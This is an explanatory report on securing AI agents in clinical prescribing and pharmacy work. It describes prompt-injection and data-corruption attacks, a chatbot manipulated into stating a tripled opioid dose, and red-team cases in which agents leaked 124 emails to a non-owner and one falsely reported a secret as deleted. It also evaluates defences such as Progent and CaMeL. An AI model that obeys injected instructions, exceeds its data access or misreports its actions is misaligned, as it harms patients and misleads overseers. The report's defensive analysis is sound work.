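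The best-documented failure of a tool server shared by many customers was at Asana, a project-management software company. Asana released an MCP server on 1 May 2025 to let customers connect AI tools to their projects. On 4 June it found that a bug could show one organisation's data to users at another, and took the server offline, according to UpGuard (2025). The data included projects, teams and tasks, limited by the user's permissions. AuthZed, which sells access-control software, attributes the bug to a logic flaw in the server's access checks.

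The fault affected about 1,000 of Asana's more than 130,000 paying customers (TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data*). It had been there for 34 days, and customers waited another 12 days for a notice. Copies in IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025) show that the public status message on 5 June described the outage as maintenance and that a message about a bug followed on 16 June. UpGuard reports no sign that attackers exploited the flaw or that users viewed other companies' data.

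Even without an attacker or a misled model, an agent that asked for its own company's tasks might have received another company's and used them in its answer, and the user might not have noticed. In a hospital, those tasks could be referrals or refill requests.

No health company appears to have publicly reported a comparable failure in an AI tool server. This is only weak evidence that none has happened, because a breach notice needn't mention that an agent was involved. The closest recent case involves Veradigm, whose record systems serve thousands of hospitals and doctors. In September 2026 it told regulators that an intruder had stolen a credential from one of its vendors. The vendor used the credential to access a Veradigm interface on behalf of Veradigm's customers, and the intruder used it to download patients' personal data, including some Social Security numbers but no medical data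 (Greig, 2026, *Electronic health record company says customer data stolen in breach*). The account doesn't mention an AI agent, but a vendor whose agent used one credential to serve many clinics would create the same risk.

Dividing a system into separate environments limits a breach only if each environment holds little data. In another case, attackers entered one cloud environment at the health technology company CareCloud in March 2026 and exposed the data of 3.7 million people, according to TechRadar's *Healthtech firm CareCloud reveals March 2026 data breach impacted 3.7 million patients*.

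### A pharmacy chain that has to combine records

Some tasks need data from several organisations. Suppose a woman takes lisinopril from her local clinic and spironolactone from a heart specialist at another hospital, and had her last potassium test at a third. No single organisation's record shows the dangerous interaction. Her pharmacy chain wants an agent to check for such interactions across 12 hospitals before the pharmacy dispenses a drug.

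With strict tenant isolation, a chain of 12 hospitals would run 12 separate agents, and none could see both of a patient's drugs if different hospitals prescribed them. The easy alternative is to give one agent a login that works at all 12 hospitals. If each has 200,000 patients, a misled agent could reach 2.4 million records. Tenant checks wouldn't stop it, because the agent has permission to read from every hospital.

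The chain can instead combine records from different hospitals for one patient at a time, while keeping different patients' records apart. When the pharmacist starts to fill the prescription, the dispensing software, not the model, supplies the patient's identity. A conventional program finds her record at each hospital and gets a token that gives access only to her medications, allergies, and potassium and kidney results. The agent works on the combined list in a temporary environment, and the pharmacy saves only the warning and the facts behind it. A compromised session can expose at most 12 records, all hers.

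This design depends on matching the right records, so the program should require several identifiers to agree. The pharmacist can also ask the patient which other medicines she takes, without reading out a list that may belong to someone else.

As with the hidden lithium prescription, the agent should tell the pharmacist when the list is incomplete, for example because one hospital's system is down or the patient has opted out of sharing. Patients who haven't opted out don't necessarily agree to sharing, because opting out can be difficult even where a hospital permits it, as CalMatters' *MyChart and a major hospital said I could opt out of sharing* (2026) describes.

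The hospitals could disclose even less by answering only whether the patient takes anything that interacts with lisinopril. That would be enough for spironolactone, but not for risks that depend on doses or on three drugs together. For example, lisinopril, a diuretic and ibuprofen can damage the kidneys in combination, and each might come from a different prescriber. The chain needs the actual drug list to check for such risks.

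A pharmacy chain that checks prescriptions against hospital records rarely needs the clinical notes. If the hospitals send only drug codes, doses and test values, an attacker has almost nowhere to plant an instruction, and an ordinary program can compare the drugs against a database without a language model. However, the program misses any medicine that appears only in a note, such as ibuprofen bought without a prescription. When the coded data leave doubt about a patient, the chain could have an AI agent read only that patient's notes, and use the program alone for everyone else's routine checks.

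## Prescribing and dispensing: limits on what the agent can change

Separating records limits what an agent can read, but an agent that writes to a record can injure a patient directly. If the refill agent renews a patient's lisinopril at ten times the dose, she may collect the tablets that afternoon and collapse the next morning, before anyone has checked the log. Opening the wrong chart is less dangerous because the patient loses some privacy but her treatment stays the same.

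Limits on what an agent can change need to cover cancelling orders as well as writing new prescriptions, because stopping a blood thinner can cause a stroke. They also need to cover changes to allergy lists and test results, since other people will base decisions on them. A clinic therefore has to list every kind of change its agent can make and set a limit for each.

Limits that are too tight also harm patients, who miss doses when nobody renews their prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) cites an estimate linking about 125,000 US deaths a year to patients not taking medicines as prescribed. That figure covers every reason for missing doses, including cost and side effects, so faster renewals could prevent only some of these deaths. Still, software that rejects an agent's order should send it to a person instead of dropping it.

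### Checking the order itself

Access scopes can't specify a dose, so the clinic has to enforce dose limits in the software that receives the agent's orders. Before a renewal goes through, that software can compare the new order with the last prescription a doctor signed. It should get the old prescription from the EHR rather than from the agent, since a misled agent could describe it wrongly.

| Limit | Rule for the refill agent | What it stops | What still gets through |
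|---|---|---|---|
| Drug allowlist | Only listed long-term medicines | Oxycodone added to a renewal | A listed drug that this patient should no longer take |
| Match with the last prescription | Same drug, strength and frequency | A tenfold dose | An old dose that has become wrong |
| Quantity limit | At most 90 days' supply, and only when the last supply is nearly used up | Stockpiling | A normal supply of the wrong drug |
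| Test condition | A recent, normal potassium result in the EHR | Lisinopril for a patient with high potassium | A false result that someone entered in the EHR |
| Daily cap | At most 40 renewals | Mass renewals | The first 40 |

Requiring a new prescription to match the old one is much stricter than setting a general maximum dose. The usual maximum for lisinopril is 80 mg a day, so a rule that refuses only higher doses would let an agent change 5 mg to 80 mg. An agent that adjusts doses can't use the matching rule, so it needs both a maximum dose and a limit on how much it can change the dose at once.

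The test condition would have stopped the dangerous lisinopril renewal that passed every access limit. Someone has to write such a condition for each drug, decide how old a result may be, and handle patients whose test results are at another hospital. That is manageable for 20 common drugs, but it would take a pharmacist months for the whole catalogue.

### What a daily cap does

Suppose a misled agent sends 60 orders a minute and the clinic stops it after 30 minutes.

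| Limit on the agent | Orders sent in 30 minutes |
|---|---|
| None | 60 × 30 = 1,800 |
| 40 a day | 40 |
| 8 in any hour | 8 |
| Drafts only | 0, with up to 1,800 drafts waiting for a signature |

In the blast-radius formula, the cap is the maximum number of actions that the surrounding systems will accept. It limits the agent even if nobody is watching, but it resets every day. An agent that goes wrong on Friday afternoon and runs until Monday morning gets four daily allowances of 40 orders, so it can send 160.

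The ordering software has to count the renewals, and it should do so per prescriber as well as per agent. Otherwise an attacker who can start ten copies of the agent gets 400 renewals a day. The software should also alert staff when the agent reaches its cap, because a misled agent can use up the day's 40 renewals in 40 seconds, and then every patient with a genuine request has to wait. The clinic can set the cap from its records of how many renewals it handles on a busy day.

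### Who proposes and who signs

Drafting an order and signing it should require different credentials. The refill agent's token lets it create a draft. The doctor then signs the draft with a credential the agent doesn't hold, which makes it a prescription that the EHR will send. FHIR supports this with a status field that marks an order as draft or active, but the field is no safeguard if the server accepts any status the agent writes. An administrator can test this by trying to create an active order with the agent's token, which the EHR should refuse.

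An agent working under a doctor's login can sign its own drafts, except for orders that need an extra signing step. The separation between drafting and signing also fails if the agent can edit a draft after the doctor has read it. The signature should therefore apply to the exact text on the doctor's screen, and any later change should return the order to the unsigned queue.

In a pharmacy, a technician may enter a prescription and count the tablets, and a pharmacist checks the result before the patient gets it. An agent in the dispensing system could take over the data entry, but it shouldn't be able to mark a prescription as checked. No single agent should both release drugs and correct the stock count, because the pharmacy uses that count to notice missing tablets.

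### Utah lets an AI renew prescriptions

Utah is testing how far a state can relax the signature requirement. Doctronic, a telehealth company, runs an AI system there that renews prescriptions for patients who apply online. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. Despite the word "draft", the parties signed it in October 2025. The state's licensing division agreed not to enforce certain professional rules against the company for 12 months, as long as the company followed the agreement.

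A patient creates an account and proves her identity, then photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The software matches the name and reads the drug and dose. It queries Surescripts, a national network that holds prescription and dispensing histories. If Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, a doctor takes over. Otherwise the AI asks the patient about her condition, side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent tests, and decides whether to renew the prescription.

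The system can renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a drug or change a treatment plan. It also can't renew controlled substances, such as opioids, which the law restricts because of their potential for abuse. The original allowlist had 192 entries, from blood pressure tablets to vitamins. After a limited number of renewals, the patient has to see a clinician. Pharmacists can see when a renewal came from an AI and can refer any such renewal to a Doctronic doctor.

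The agreement removes human review in three phases:

| Phase | Cases | Review by a doctor |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 patients | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 patients | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

The state has since made the first step slower. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now needs its own 250 filled prescriptions and the office's approval before it can move to phase two. If the groups are the allowlist's nine drug classes, doctors will check at least 2,250 renewals in advance. The change is useful because 250 cases can't rule out rare errors. If doctors found no dangerous renewal among 250, the true rate could still be about 1.2%.

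### What the allowlist misses

The list includes lisinopril, spironolactone, and levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone. Doctors normally order regular blood tests for patients on any of the three, yet the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says the list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The office uses this claim to argue against requiring access to patients' health records, reasoning that the riskiest drugs have already been removed.

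The refill patient from the earlier example could therefore apply. The AI would probably notice that she takes both drugs, because it checks for interactions and Surescripts would list them. But many patients take the two together safely under monitoring, so the decision depends on her potassium level. A dispensing history doesn't contain test results, and the AI may have to rely on her own report that her last potassium test was normal.

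The office recommended in May 2026 that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or book a free telehealth appointment, and that it record the reasons when patients decline. It rejected a strict requirement because patients without a regular doctor might lose access. It also pointed out that doctors often have little information when they handle ordinary renewals, since a covering doctor may work through a queue of requests without looking closely at recent tests. The comparison is fair for a single renewal, but an automated system could repeat the same flaw across thousands.

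The same document proposes stricter rules for some listed drugs. Before renewing the blood thinners apixaban or rivaroxaban, the AI would have to ask about bleeding, new painkillers and planned procedures, and refer any "yes" to a doctor. The first fill would last 30 days, and the patient would need current test results on file and a doctor's visit at about day 90. Chlorthalidone, a diuretic, would require a blood test within 30 days of the first refill. The document sets no such condition for lisinopril or spironolactone. The state has removed flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, and butalbital, a barbiturate in some headache tablets, from the list.

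### Results so far

The pilot went live in January 2026. In a letter dated 20 April and signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend it. The Utah Department of Commerce refused a day later because a doctor was still reviewing every renewal before it went out (*DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation*, 2026).

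In July, Doctronic expected to move to fully automated refills soon (ABC News, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026). In August, its Utah pilot was still in phase one, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, which also reported results from the first five months. The pilot's initial term ended in October 2026, and the state treats any extension as a new decision.

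Over those five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The first doctor to review a recommendation agreed 91% of the time and otherwise asked for more information. A second doctor then reviewed the disputed cases, and in 97% of all recommended renewals, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. Doctors thought the AI had been too cautious in 31% of the cases it didn't approve.

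These figures suggest that about 2 in every 100 requests would end in a renewal that neither doctor had endorsed. These renewals wouldn't necessarily be harmful, since the doctors may only have wanted another answer from the patient. But 10,000 requests would produce about 216 of them, and a 5–10% sample in phase three would include only 11 to 22.

A deeper weakness in the results is that the reviewers are Doctronic's own doctors, and they judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient misremembers her potassium result, the AI and the doctor can agree and both be wrong. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other, but that comparison has the same limitation. The state has started an independent evaluation.

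The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no reports of serious safety incidents after about three months (*Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*). Incidents may go unnoticed, however, because the doctor who wrote the original prescription gets no alert when Doctronic renews it, although the renewal does appear in Surescripts (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2026). If the patient later develops high potassium, her doctor may not know that Doctronic renewed the prescription.

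### The tripled opioid dose

In January 2026, researchers at Mindgard, a company that sells security testing for AI systems, tested Doctronic's public chatbot. Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* first reported that they got it to state three times the usual dose of OxyContin, a brand of oxycodone, as the standard dose. They also got it to describe methamphetamine as a treatment.

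Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-chief executive, replied, "that text doesn’t authorize a prescription". In MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah’s Rx Refill Bot*, Pavelle adds that the Utah system differs from the one Mindgard tested. It renews only what a doctor has already prescribed and checks doses against outside databases. The chatbot can't alter the code that enforces the drug list. The altered answers stayed within one session and didn't affect other users.

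The reply is convincing about the order itself, because OxyContin isn't on the list, the patient would need an existing prescription, and the system can't raise a dose. If the software works as Pavelle describes, even a completely misled model can't send the order. But outsiders haven't confirmed that description. Mindgard's founder said the firm couldn't prove or disprove that a separate version existed.

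The chatbot sends out medical summaries as well as orders, and Axios reported that a malicious user could influence the summaries. When a case goes to a doctor, a false summary can go with it through the channel the company built for such handoffs. The drug allowlist no longer applies at that point, because the doctor can prescribe drugs the AI can't.

A doctor would probably be suspicious of a tripled opioid dose, but would not be suspicious of "Potassium 4.4 last week", because it is a normal result. A patient in a hurry could type that without intending to attack the system. The software should therefore show where each statement came from, for example by listing laboratory results separately from results the patient reported. A doctor who sees "reported by patient, no laboratory record" knows what to check. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy concluded that the pilot's safeguards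 greatly limit the likelihood of harm to "typical users", which leaves open how well they would work against someone trying to deceive the system.

### Signing for controlled drugs

US law is stricter about who signs for controlled drugs. Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) rules that took effect in 2010 require a doctor who prescribes these drugs electronically to sign with two of three proofs of identity: something she knows, such as a password; something she has, such as a device that generates codes; or a physical trait, such as a fingerprint. The device must be separate from the computer she is using. Someone must verify her identity before she gets these credentials, and it takes two people to give her signing rights in the software.

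Staff may prepare the prescription as the practitioner's "agent", a term in the rules that long predates AI agents. But the practitioner must sign it personally and may not let anyone else use her device or password. She can sign several prescriptions at once only if they are all for the same patient.

An AI agent can therefore draft a controlled prescription but can't sign it. If the planted letter gets the refill agent to draft a prescription for a month's supply of oxycodone, the draft stays at the signing screen until the doctor enters her password and the code from her device. Federal law also forbids refills of oxycodone, so every supply needs a new signed prescription.

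A clinic would undo this protection if it gave the agent the doctor's password and access to the codes, for instance through an app on a machine the agent controls. It would also break the DEA's rules. An agent that operates ordinary screens might change what the doctor sees while she is signing, so the clinic should end the agent's control of the screen before the signing step begins.

The rules don't cover lisinopril, or drugs such as methotrexate and warfarin, which can kill at the wrong dose but have little potential for abuse. A hospital can require the same two-factor signature for these drugs, but requiring it for every drug would take doctors a lot of time.

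By contrast, Utah's pilot lets an AI renew prescriptions for ordinary drugs under a licensed doctor's name. The state counts the doctor as having approved a renewal if the AI followed a protocol that doctors had set. From phase two on, the name no longer means that anyone checked the order before it went out. Sara Gerke, Glenn Cohen and Ravi Parikh question whether federal law allows this, because the law requires a licensed practitioner to do the prescribing. They also ask whether the Food and Drug Administration should review the system as a medical device, according to Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot*.

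### Stolen prescriber accounts

A doctor's authority to sign prescriptions is valuable to thieves, who can misuse it without AI. US prosecutors have charged office staff with using an employer's e-prescribing login to order opioids, and outsiders with sending forged electronic prescriptions in doctors' names.

Two-factor signing stops a thief who has only the password. It is weaker against a colleague who knows where the doctor leaves her device. It also fails if a thief uses a doctor's personal details to open a new account in her name, because the thief then receives the device and passes every later check. The identity check at enrolment is the main defence against such fraud.

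The pharmacy sees a valid prescription in each case, so the doctor is often the person best placed to notice a forgery. She can look for drugs she never ordered in her state's prescription monitoring database, which records controlled drugs that pharmacies have dispensed. For other drugs, agents could make forgeries harder to notice. A doctor who signs 20 renewals a day may recognise a strange one, but if an automated system sends hundreds under her name, a forged order is easy to miss. If the EHR records the agent's identifier next to hers, she can filter out the agent's orders.

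### Can another model catch the errors?

A clinic could have a second model check each order instead of relying on people. Ghafouri (2026) tested this in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* by planting known errors. The study used MedAgentBench, a simulated EHR with 300 tasks written by doctors and the records of 100 de-identified patients. Agents use it to look up results, record vital signs, and order drugs, tests and referrals.

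Ghafouri took 193 task records that were correct at every step, 56 of which she scripted herself, and made 416 faulty copies, each with a single error. Six openly available models judged the correct and faulty versions separately. Comparing the pairs matters because a judge that flags every record would catch every error and still be useless.

The table shows how often a majority of the judges caught each kind of error when they could see the agent's actions, the EHR's responses and the agent's reasoning. The rule-based checker is ordinary software that, for example, compares doses and looks for required tests.

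| Planted error | Cases | Majority of judges | Rule-based checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 18 | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 100% | 30% |
| Order that contradicts the test result, or a needed order left out | 60 | 85% | 100% |
| Required test skipped | 38 | 95% | 100% |
| Test result misreported | 60 | 35% | 70% |
| Action reported but never done | 60 | 90% | 100% |
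| Wrong drug, test or referral code | 60 | 100% | 0% |
| All errors | 416 | 87% | 71% |

The judges caught about 362 of the 416 errors. Together, the judges and the checker caught about 404 (97%), because each caught some errors the other missed. Adding more judges helped much less, since they tended to miss the same errors.

The judges' performance depended heavily on what they could see. When they saw only the agent's final answer, they couldn't detect errors that left that answer unchanged, and they wrongly flagged 56% of the correct records. Seeing the EHR's actual responses helped most. Seeing the agent's reasoning didn't improve their overall performance and made them worse at spotting misreported test results. A clinic that uses a model to check orders should therefore give it the laboratory record and probably leave out the agent's explanation.

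Misreported results were the hardest errors to catch, and they are the kind that would get lisinopril renewed for a patient with high potassium. In nine of 40 sampled "safe" verdicts, the judge noted in its explanation that the agent's number contradicted the record but didn't treat this as a reason to object. Having an ordinary program copy the number directly from the laboratory record avoids the problem.

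MedGemma, the one judge with extra medical training, missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses. The other five judges caught all nine. A hospital therefore can't assume that a medical model is the safer checker. A simple dose comparison would have caught all nine overdoses.

False alarms would be a burden in daily use. Ghafouri calculates that if 1% of cases contain an error, only a quarter of the best judge's warnings would be right. At 40 orders a day, staff would see between one and two warnings a day. They can cope with that number, but they may learn to dismiss the warnings.

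The study doesn't cover deliberate attacks. The planted errors resemble honest mistakes, and nobody tried to persuade the judges that a wrong order was right. The tasks were also short, only 12 of the errors fell in the most serious class, and no clinician reviewed the severity ratings. The simulated EHR never carried out the orders, so the judges were checking proposals. Checking at that stage is right, as long as the clinic holds each order until the verdict arrives.

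### What a busy reviewer adds

Human review is the last check before the pharmacy, and it can catch problems no rule covers. The American College of Physicians points out that a refill request may reveal a worsening condition or a complication of the drug. A doctor who knows the patient may remember that she has been dizzy, or that a specialist planned to stop her lisinopril.

How thoroughly a doctor can review the agent's drafts depends on the time available. At one minute each, reviewing 40 drafts a day takes 40 minutes. If a misled agent produces 1,800 drafts, proper review would take 30 hours, so a doctor who clears them in an afternoon can't be reading them. The daily cap should therefore cover drafts as well as sent orders.

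Doctors also pay less attention after a long run of correct drafts. If 99 in 100 are correct, a doctor who approves everything is right 99% of the time and doesn't find out which approval was wrong. The screen can help by showing what is unusual. For the lisinopril renewal, it could show the last signed dose next to the proposed one, along with the latest potassium result and its date, taken directly from the laboratory. A draft that matches on every point needs only a glance, but a missing or abnormal result should block one-click approval.

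Some renewals may not need a doctor. If the gate has confirmed the drug, dose, quantity and a recent normal test, a tired reviewer adds little, and her time would be better spent on the requests the gate refused. This argument is much weaker when the software can't see the test results, as in Utah for patients who don't share their records. The reviewer then needs to see the results too, because otherwise she would only be repeating the software's approval of an unverified statement.

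A clinic can measure its reviewers the way Ghafouri measured the judges. It can occasionally place a false draft in the queue, such as a lisinopril renewal for an invented patient with high potassium, and count how many the doctors catch. The software must prevent test drafts from reaching a pharmacy, even if a doctor signs them. If the doctors catch nine in ten, the review is worth their time. If they catch three in ten, the clinic should lower the cap, add a rule for the errors they miss, or give them more time.

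## What tests and deployments show about the measures together

A hospital would run sandboxes, network limits, restricted credentials and order checks together, but few organisations have published the results of doing so. The most detailed account from a health company is by Maiti, vice-president of trust at the health technology company Commure and chief executive of nFactor Technologies. These roles give Maiti inside knowledge, but also an interest in presenting the design favourably.

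The company's nine agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that gives a model a command line, files, saved memory and messaging accounts. Maiti's design protects them with four layers. gVisor isolates each agent, a credential proxy holds the keys, and an egress allowlist limits where each agent can connect. The last layer is text that the model reads: a header identifying each message's sender, labels that mark outside content as untrusted, and rules such as asking the user when in doubt. Unlike the other three layers, the labels and rules work only if the model follows them, and Maiti calls this layer the most brittle.

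### Twelve keys on one machine

On 11 March 2026, an AI agent that audits the fleet searched all nine machines for exposed keys and loose file permissions. It found four high-severity faults on three machines. One machine had 12 keys in its command-line startup file, including a GitHub token and Amazon cloud credentials. That machine and a second one also had configuration files containing many credentials that any local program could read. A third had an Amazon key in its command-line startup file. Automated procedures fixed all four faults the same day, and the other six machines had nothing worse than low-severity findings.

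A hospital could easily make these ordinary mistakes too, so the audit is evidence that regular checks are worthwhile. But the repair may have been incomplete. It removed the keys from the command-line files but saved backups, and Maiti doesn't mention replacing the keys. Unless they were replaced, anyone who had already copied them could still use them. The medium-severity findings, which included access tokens in loose settings files, were still unresolved.

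The company had introduced a hardened machine image on 16 February, with tighter permissions on files that hold secrets, and another on 9 March. Two days later, the audit still found keys where the original image had kept them. Some machines may have predated the new images, or users may have added keys afterwards. Either way, an administrator who read only the company's security standard would have been misinformed about those machines.

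Maiti reports results from a 90-day deployment, but the dated events cover only the 36 days from 3 February to 11 March. More importantly, the full design was still a "migration target", so most of it wasn't yet protecting the fleet.

| Control | 3 February | 16 February | 9 March | Planned design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | None | None | Separate user accounts | gVisor |
| Stored keys | In command-line files | In restricted files | In restricted files | Credential proxy |
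| Outgoing connections | Unrestricted | Unrestricted | Filtered by name | Allowlist for each agent |

All nine agents already had the rules for the model, so the before-and-after comparison concerns firewalls, file permissions and logging. It lists the controls in place at each date, not the attacks they stopped. Maiti writes that labelling untrusted content made the model less likely to obey injected instructions in the company's tests, but gives no figures.

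What a hospital can learn from these agents is also limited, because their work involves services other than health record and pharmacy systems. The planned allowlists let engineering agents contact Anthropic, GitHub and the project tracker Linear, and let operations agents contact Anthropic, Slack and Telegram. Data could also leave through GitHub, Slack and Telegram, since outsiders can open accounts there.

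### Eleven cases from a laboratory

Maiti matches the design's layers to eleven cases from *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) to show that the design would stop real attacks. The OpenClaw agents in that study ran on either Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5, and had email accounts, saved memory, unrestricted command lines and a connection to the messaging service Discord. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers used the agents and tried to break them.

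The agents obeyed most requests from people who weren't their owners, as long as the request didn't look openly harmful. One agent refused to give out a social security number but then forwarded the whole email, which contained the number along with bank and medical details. Another reset its own email program to protect a stranger's secret and reported the secret deleted, although the message was still on the provider's server. Two agents told to answer each other's messages did so for at least nine days. Ten emails with large attachments overloaded a mail server.

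Some attacks failed, including an attempt to get an agent to forge an email's sender. The study shows that such attacks can succeed but wasn't designed to measure how often they do. The agents also had none of the tool restrictions that a hospital would want.

Maiti gives inconsistent totals for how many of the eleven cases the design covers. It covers all eleven according to the abstract, but the text lists nine direct defences, one partial defence and one case outside the design's scope. The table shows only eight direct defences, because one of the nine was a case of agents helping each other, which needed no defence. More importantly, nobody ran the attacks against the protected fleet, so the coverage has been argued for but not tested.

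Maiti's argument is weak where it credits the sandbox with containing several of the cases, because Shapira and colleagues already ran each agent in its own isolated virtual machine. The isolation kept the agents away from the researchers' computers, but every failure still happened because the agents were allowed to use the email accounts and chat channels. gVisor with limits on memory and processes could have stopped runaway programs, but it wouldn't have protected a mail server outside the sandbox from large attachments.

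### The 124 emails

The best case for testing the allowlist is the disclosure of 124 email records, which Maiti assigns to the allowlist and the untrusted-content labels. A researcher complained to Ash, an agent he didn't own, that his emails had gone missing. In a private Discord channel, he said he was running late and asked for a table of all emails since the previous day. Within about fifteen minutes of the channel's first message, Ash gave him a file listing the sender, subject and number of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to him. It later gave him the contents of nine emails between other people.

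An egress allowlist wouldn't have stopped this. Discord was the agents' main channel for talking to their owners, so any list that let Ash do its job would have had to include it. The file went out through the same connection as every legitimate reply. Maiti's operations agents could leak a file the same way through Slack or Telegram.

The other infrastructure layers would also have let the request through. Ash had permission to read the mailbox, so a sandbox would not have blocked the request, and a credential proxy would have added the mailbox password to it. A trusted header would only have confirmed the sender's identity, since he was already using his own name. The only remaining safeguard was the model's judgement, which had failed.

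If ordinary software in the mail tool had taken the researcher's identity from his Discord account and returned only emails he had sent or received, he would have got only his own four messages. A pharmacy's chat agent needs the same limit, so that a patient who asks for "all recent messages" gets only her own.

The allowlist does better in another case, in which an impostor got an agent to send defamatory claims to its whole mailing list. Maiti's engineering agents couldn't do this because his allowlists block outgoing email. The block doesn't hinder their work because they have no reason to send email, whereas the laboratory agents did.

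### Privilege limits in controlled tests

Stronger evidence comes from experiments that run the same attacks with and without a limit on the agent. Many use AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, team-messaging, travel and office tasks in which attackers hide instructions in the data that tools return.

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, tested a pre-execution gate with rules that a language model writes for each task. For example, when a doctor asks to renew patient 4417's lisinopril, the model sees only this request and the list of tools. It writes a policy that might allow the agent to read that patient's prescriptions and to draft an order if the drug is lisinopril. Ordinary software blocks every other call. As the agent learns more, the model can propose changes to the policy, and a solver, a program that checks logical formulas, compares the old and new versions. If the new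 policy only removes permissions, it takes effect at once. If it adds any, somebody has to approve it. A planted line about oxycodone might fool the model into proposing a new permission, but the solver would still detect the addition.

Shi and colleagues ran their main test with GPT-4o and automatically approved every expansion of the agent's policy, to imitate a careless user. Attack success on AgentDojo still fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. The rate was 2.5% when the first policy was never updated, and zero when a security-minded person reviewed the first policy and each expansion. Only 6% of policy changes were expansions, so a reviewer wouldn't have had to approve many.

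CaMeL, a design by Debenedetti and colleagues, separates planning from reading. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, one model receives the user's request and writes a short program of tool calls. A second model, which has no tools, reads untrusted text and extracts values from it. The software that runs the program labels each value with its origin and checks those labels before every tool call. Because the plan is fixed in advance, a planted letter couldn't add an order. It could still change a value that the second model extracts, such as a potassium result, but a rule could refuse any potassium value that didn't come from the laboratory.

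*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed 67% of AgentDojo tasks with its security property intact. The protection doesn't account for all of the remaining third, since unprotected agents also fail some tasks. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to an unprotected agent's, while *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes a modest loss. Developers have to rebuild an agent to use CaMeL, whereas Progent fits between an existing agent and its tools.

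In *AgenTRIM*, Betser, Bose and colleagues (2026) check what each tool actually does before deployment, then offer the agent only the tools its current step needs. They report much lower attack success on AgentDojo, with high task performance. They also count failing to call a needed tool as a fault, which matters in a clinic, where an agent may skip a patient identity check.

In a related design, Ji and colleagues label every agent, tool and database in advance and block forbidden paths between them. No attack in their benchmarks succeeded, and the agent completed as many tasks as an unprotected one. They assume that the tools are trustworthy, so the result doesn't cover a hostile MCP server.

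### Attackers who adapt

Most of these tests used attacks written before the defence existed, but a real attacker can study the defence and try again. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites work by Nasr and colleagues, who adapted their attacks to twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve, although the original evaluations of many of these defences reported almost no successful attacks.

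Limits outside the model seem to hold up better, but the evidence is thin. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested one such defence and found that fixed attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time and adaptive attacks 2.6%. Adaptive attacks should do at least as well as fixed ones, so the lower rate probably reflects chance or a weak attacker. Shi and colleagues tried three adaptive attacks on their own system and found only small increases in attack success. *AutoDojo* (2026) also tested Progent with adaptive attacks, but it developed them against a different policy-writing model from the one used in the final test, so it treats its success rates as a lower bound.

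Attacks that corrupt an agent's data are more worrying than those that give it hidden instructions. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested both on AgentDojo with GPT-5.2. Hidden instructions almost never worked, even without an added defence, but corrupted data worked in about half of the attacks. Progent and CaMeL's normal setting each stopped only about half of the successful ones.

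| Attack and model | Limit | Success without the limit | Success with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions, GPT-4o | Progent | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| Hidden instructions, Claude Sonnet 4 | Progent | 6.8% | 0.5% |
| Corrupted data, GPT-5.2 | Progent | 49.1% | 22.2% |
| Corrupted data, GPT-5.2 | CaMeL, normal setting | 49.1% | 23.1% |
| Corrupted data, GPT-5.2 | CaMeL, strict setting | 49.1% | 0% |

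CaMeL's normal setting failed because of a gap in the software. When the second model extracted a value from a tool's reply, the value lost the label marking it as untrusted and so passed the later checks. The design could in principle have caught these attacks, but a hospital relies on the software as built, so it should test whether the labels stay attached at every step.

The form of the agent's actions also matters. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted Progent and a CaMeL-style control to agents that type free-form commands, and tested them with five models, each on 200 combinations of attack and task. Neither control measurably improved security, though the paper limits this conclusion to its own adaptations. Still, it is much easier to write a rule for a named tool with fixed inputs than for any command an agent might type.

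### What carries over to clinical work

The method carries over best to agents like the refill agent, which makes structured calls with a patient number, a drug and a dose. Software can check each of these against the doctor's request. Progent doesn't support agents that work by clicking on ordinary screens.

AgentDojo percentages can't be applied directly to hospitals, so a near-zero score quoted by a vendor is little evidence of a hospital's own risk. The benchmark contains no clinical tasks, and its standard attacks are now too weak to distinguish between defences on newer models. Only 0.2% of them succeeded against GPT-5.2 with no added defence, yet nearly half of the indirect attacks selected for Chen and colleagues' simulated hospital succeeded against the same model.

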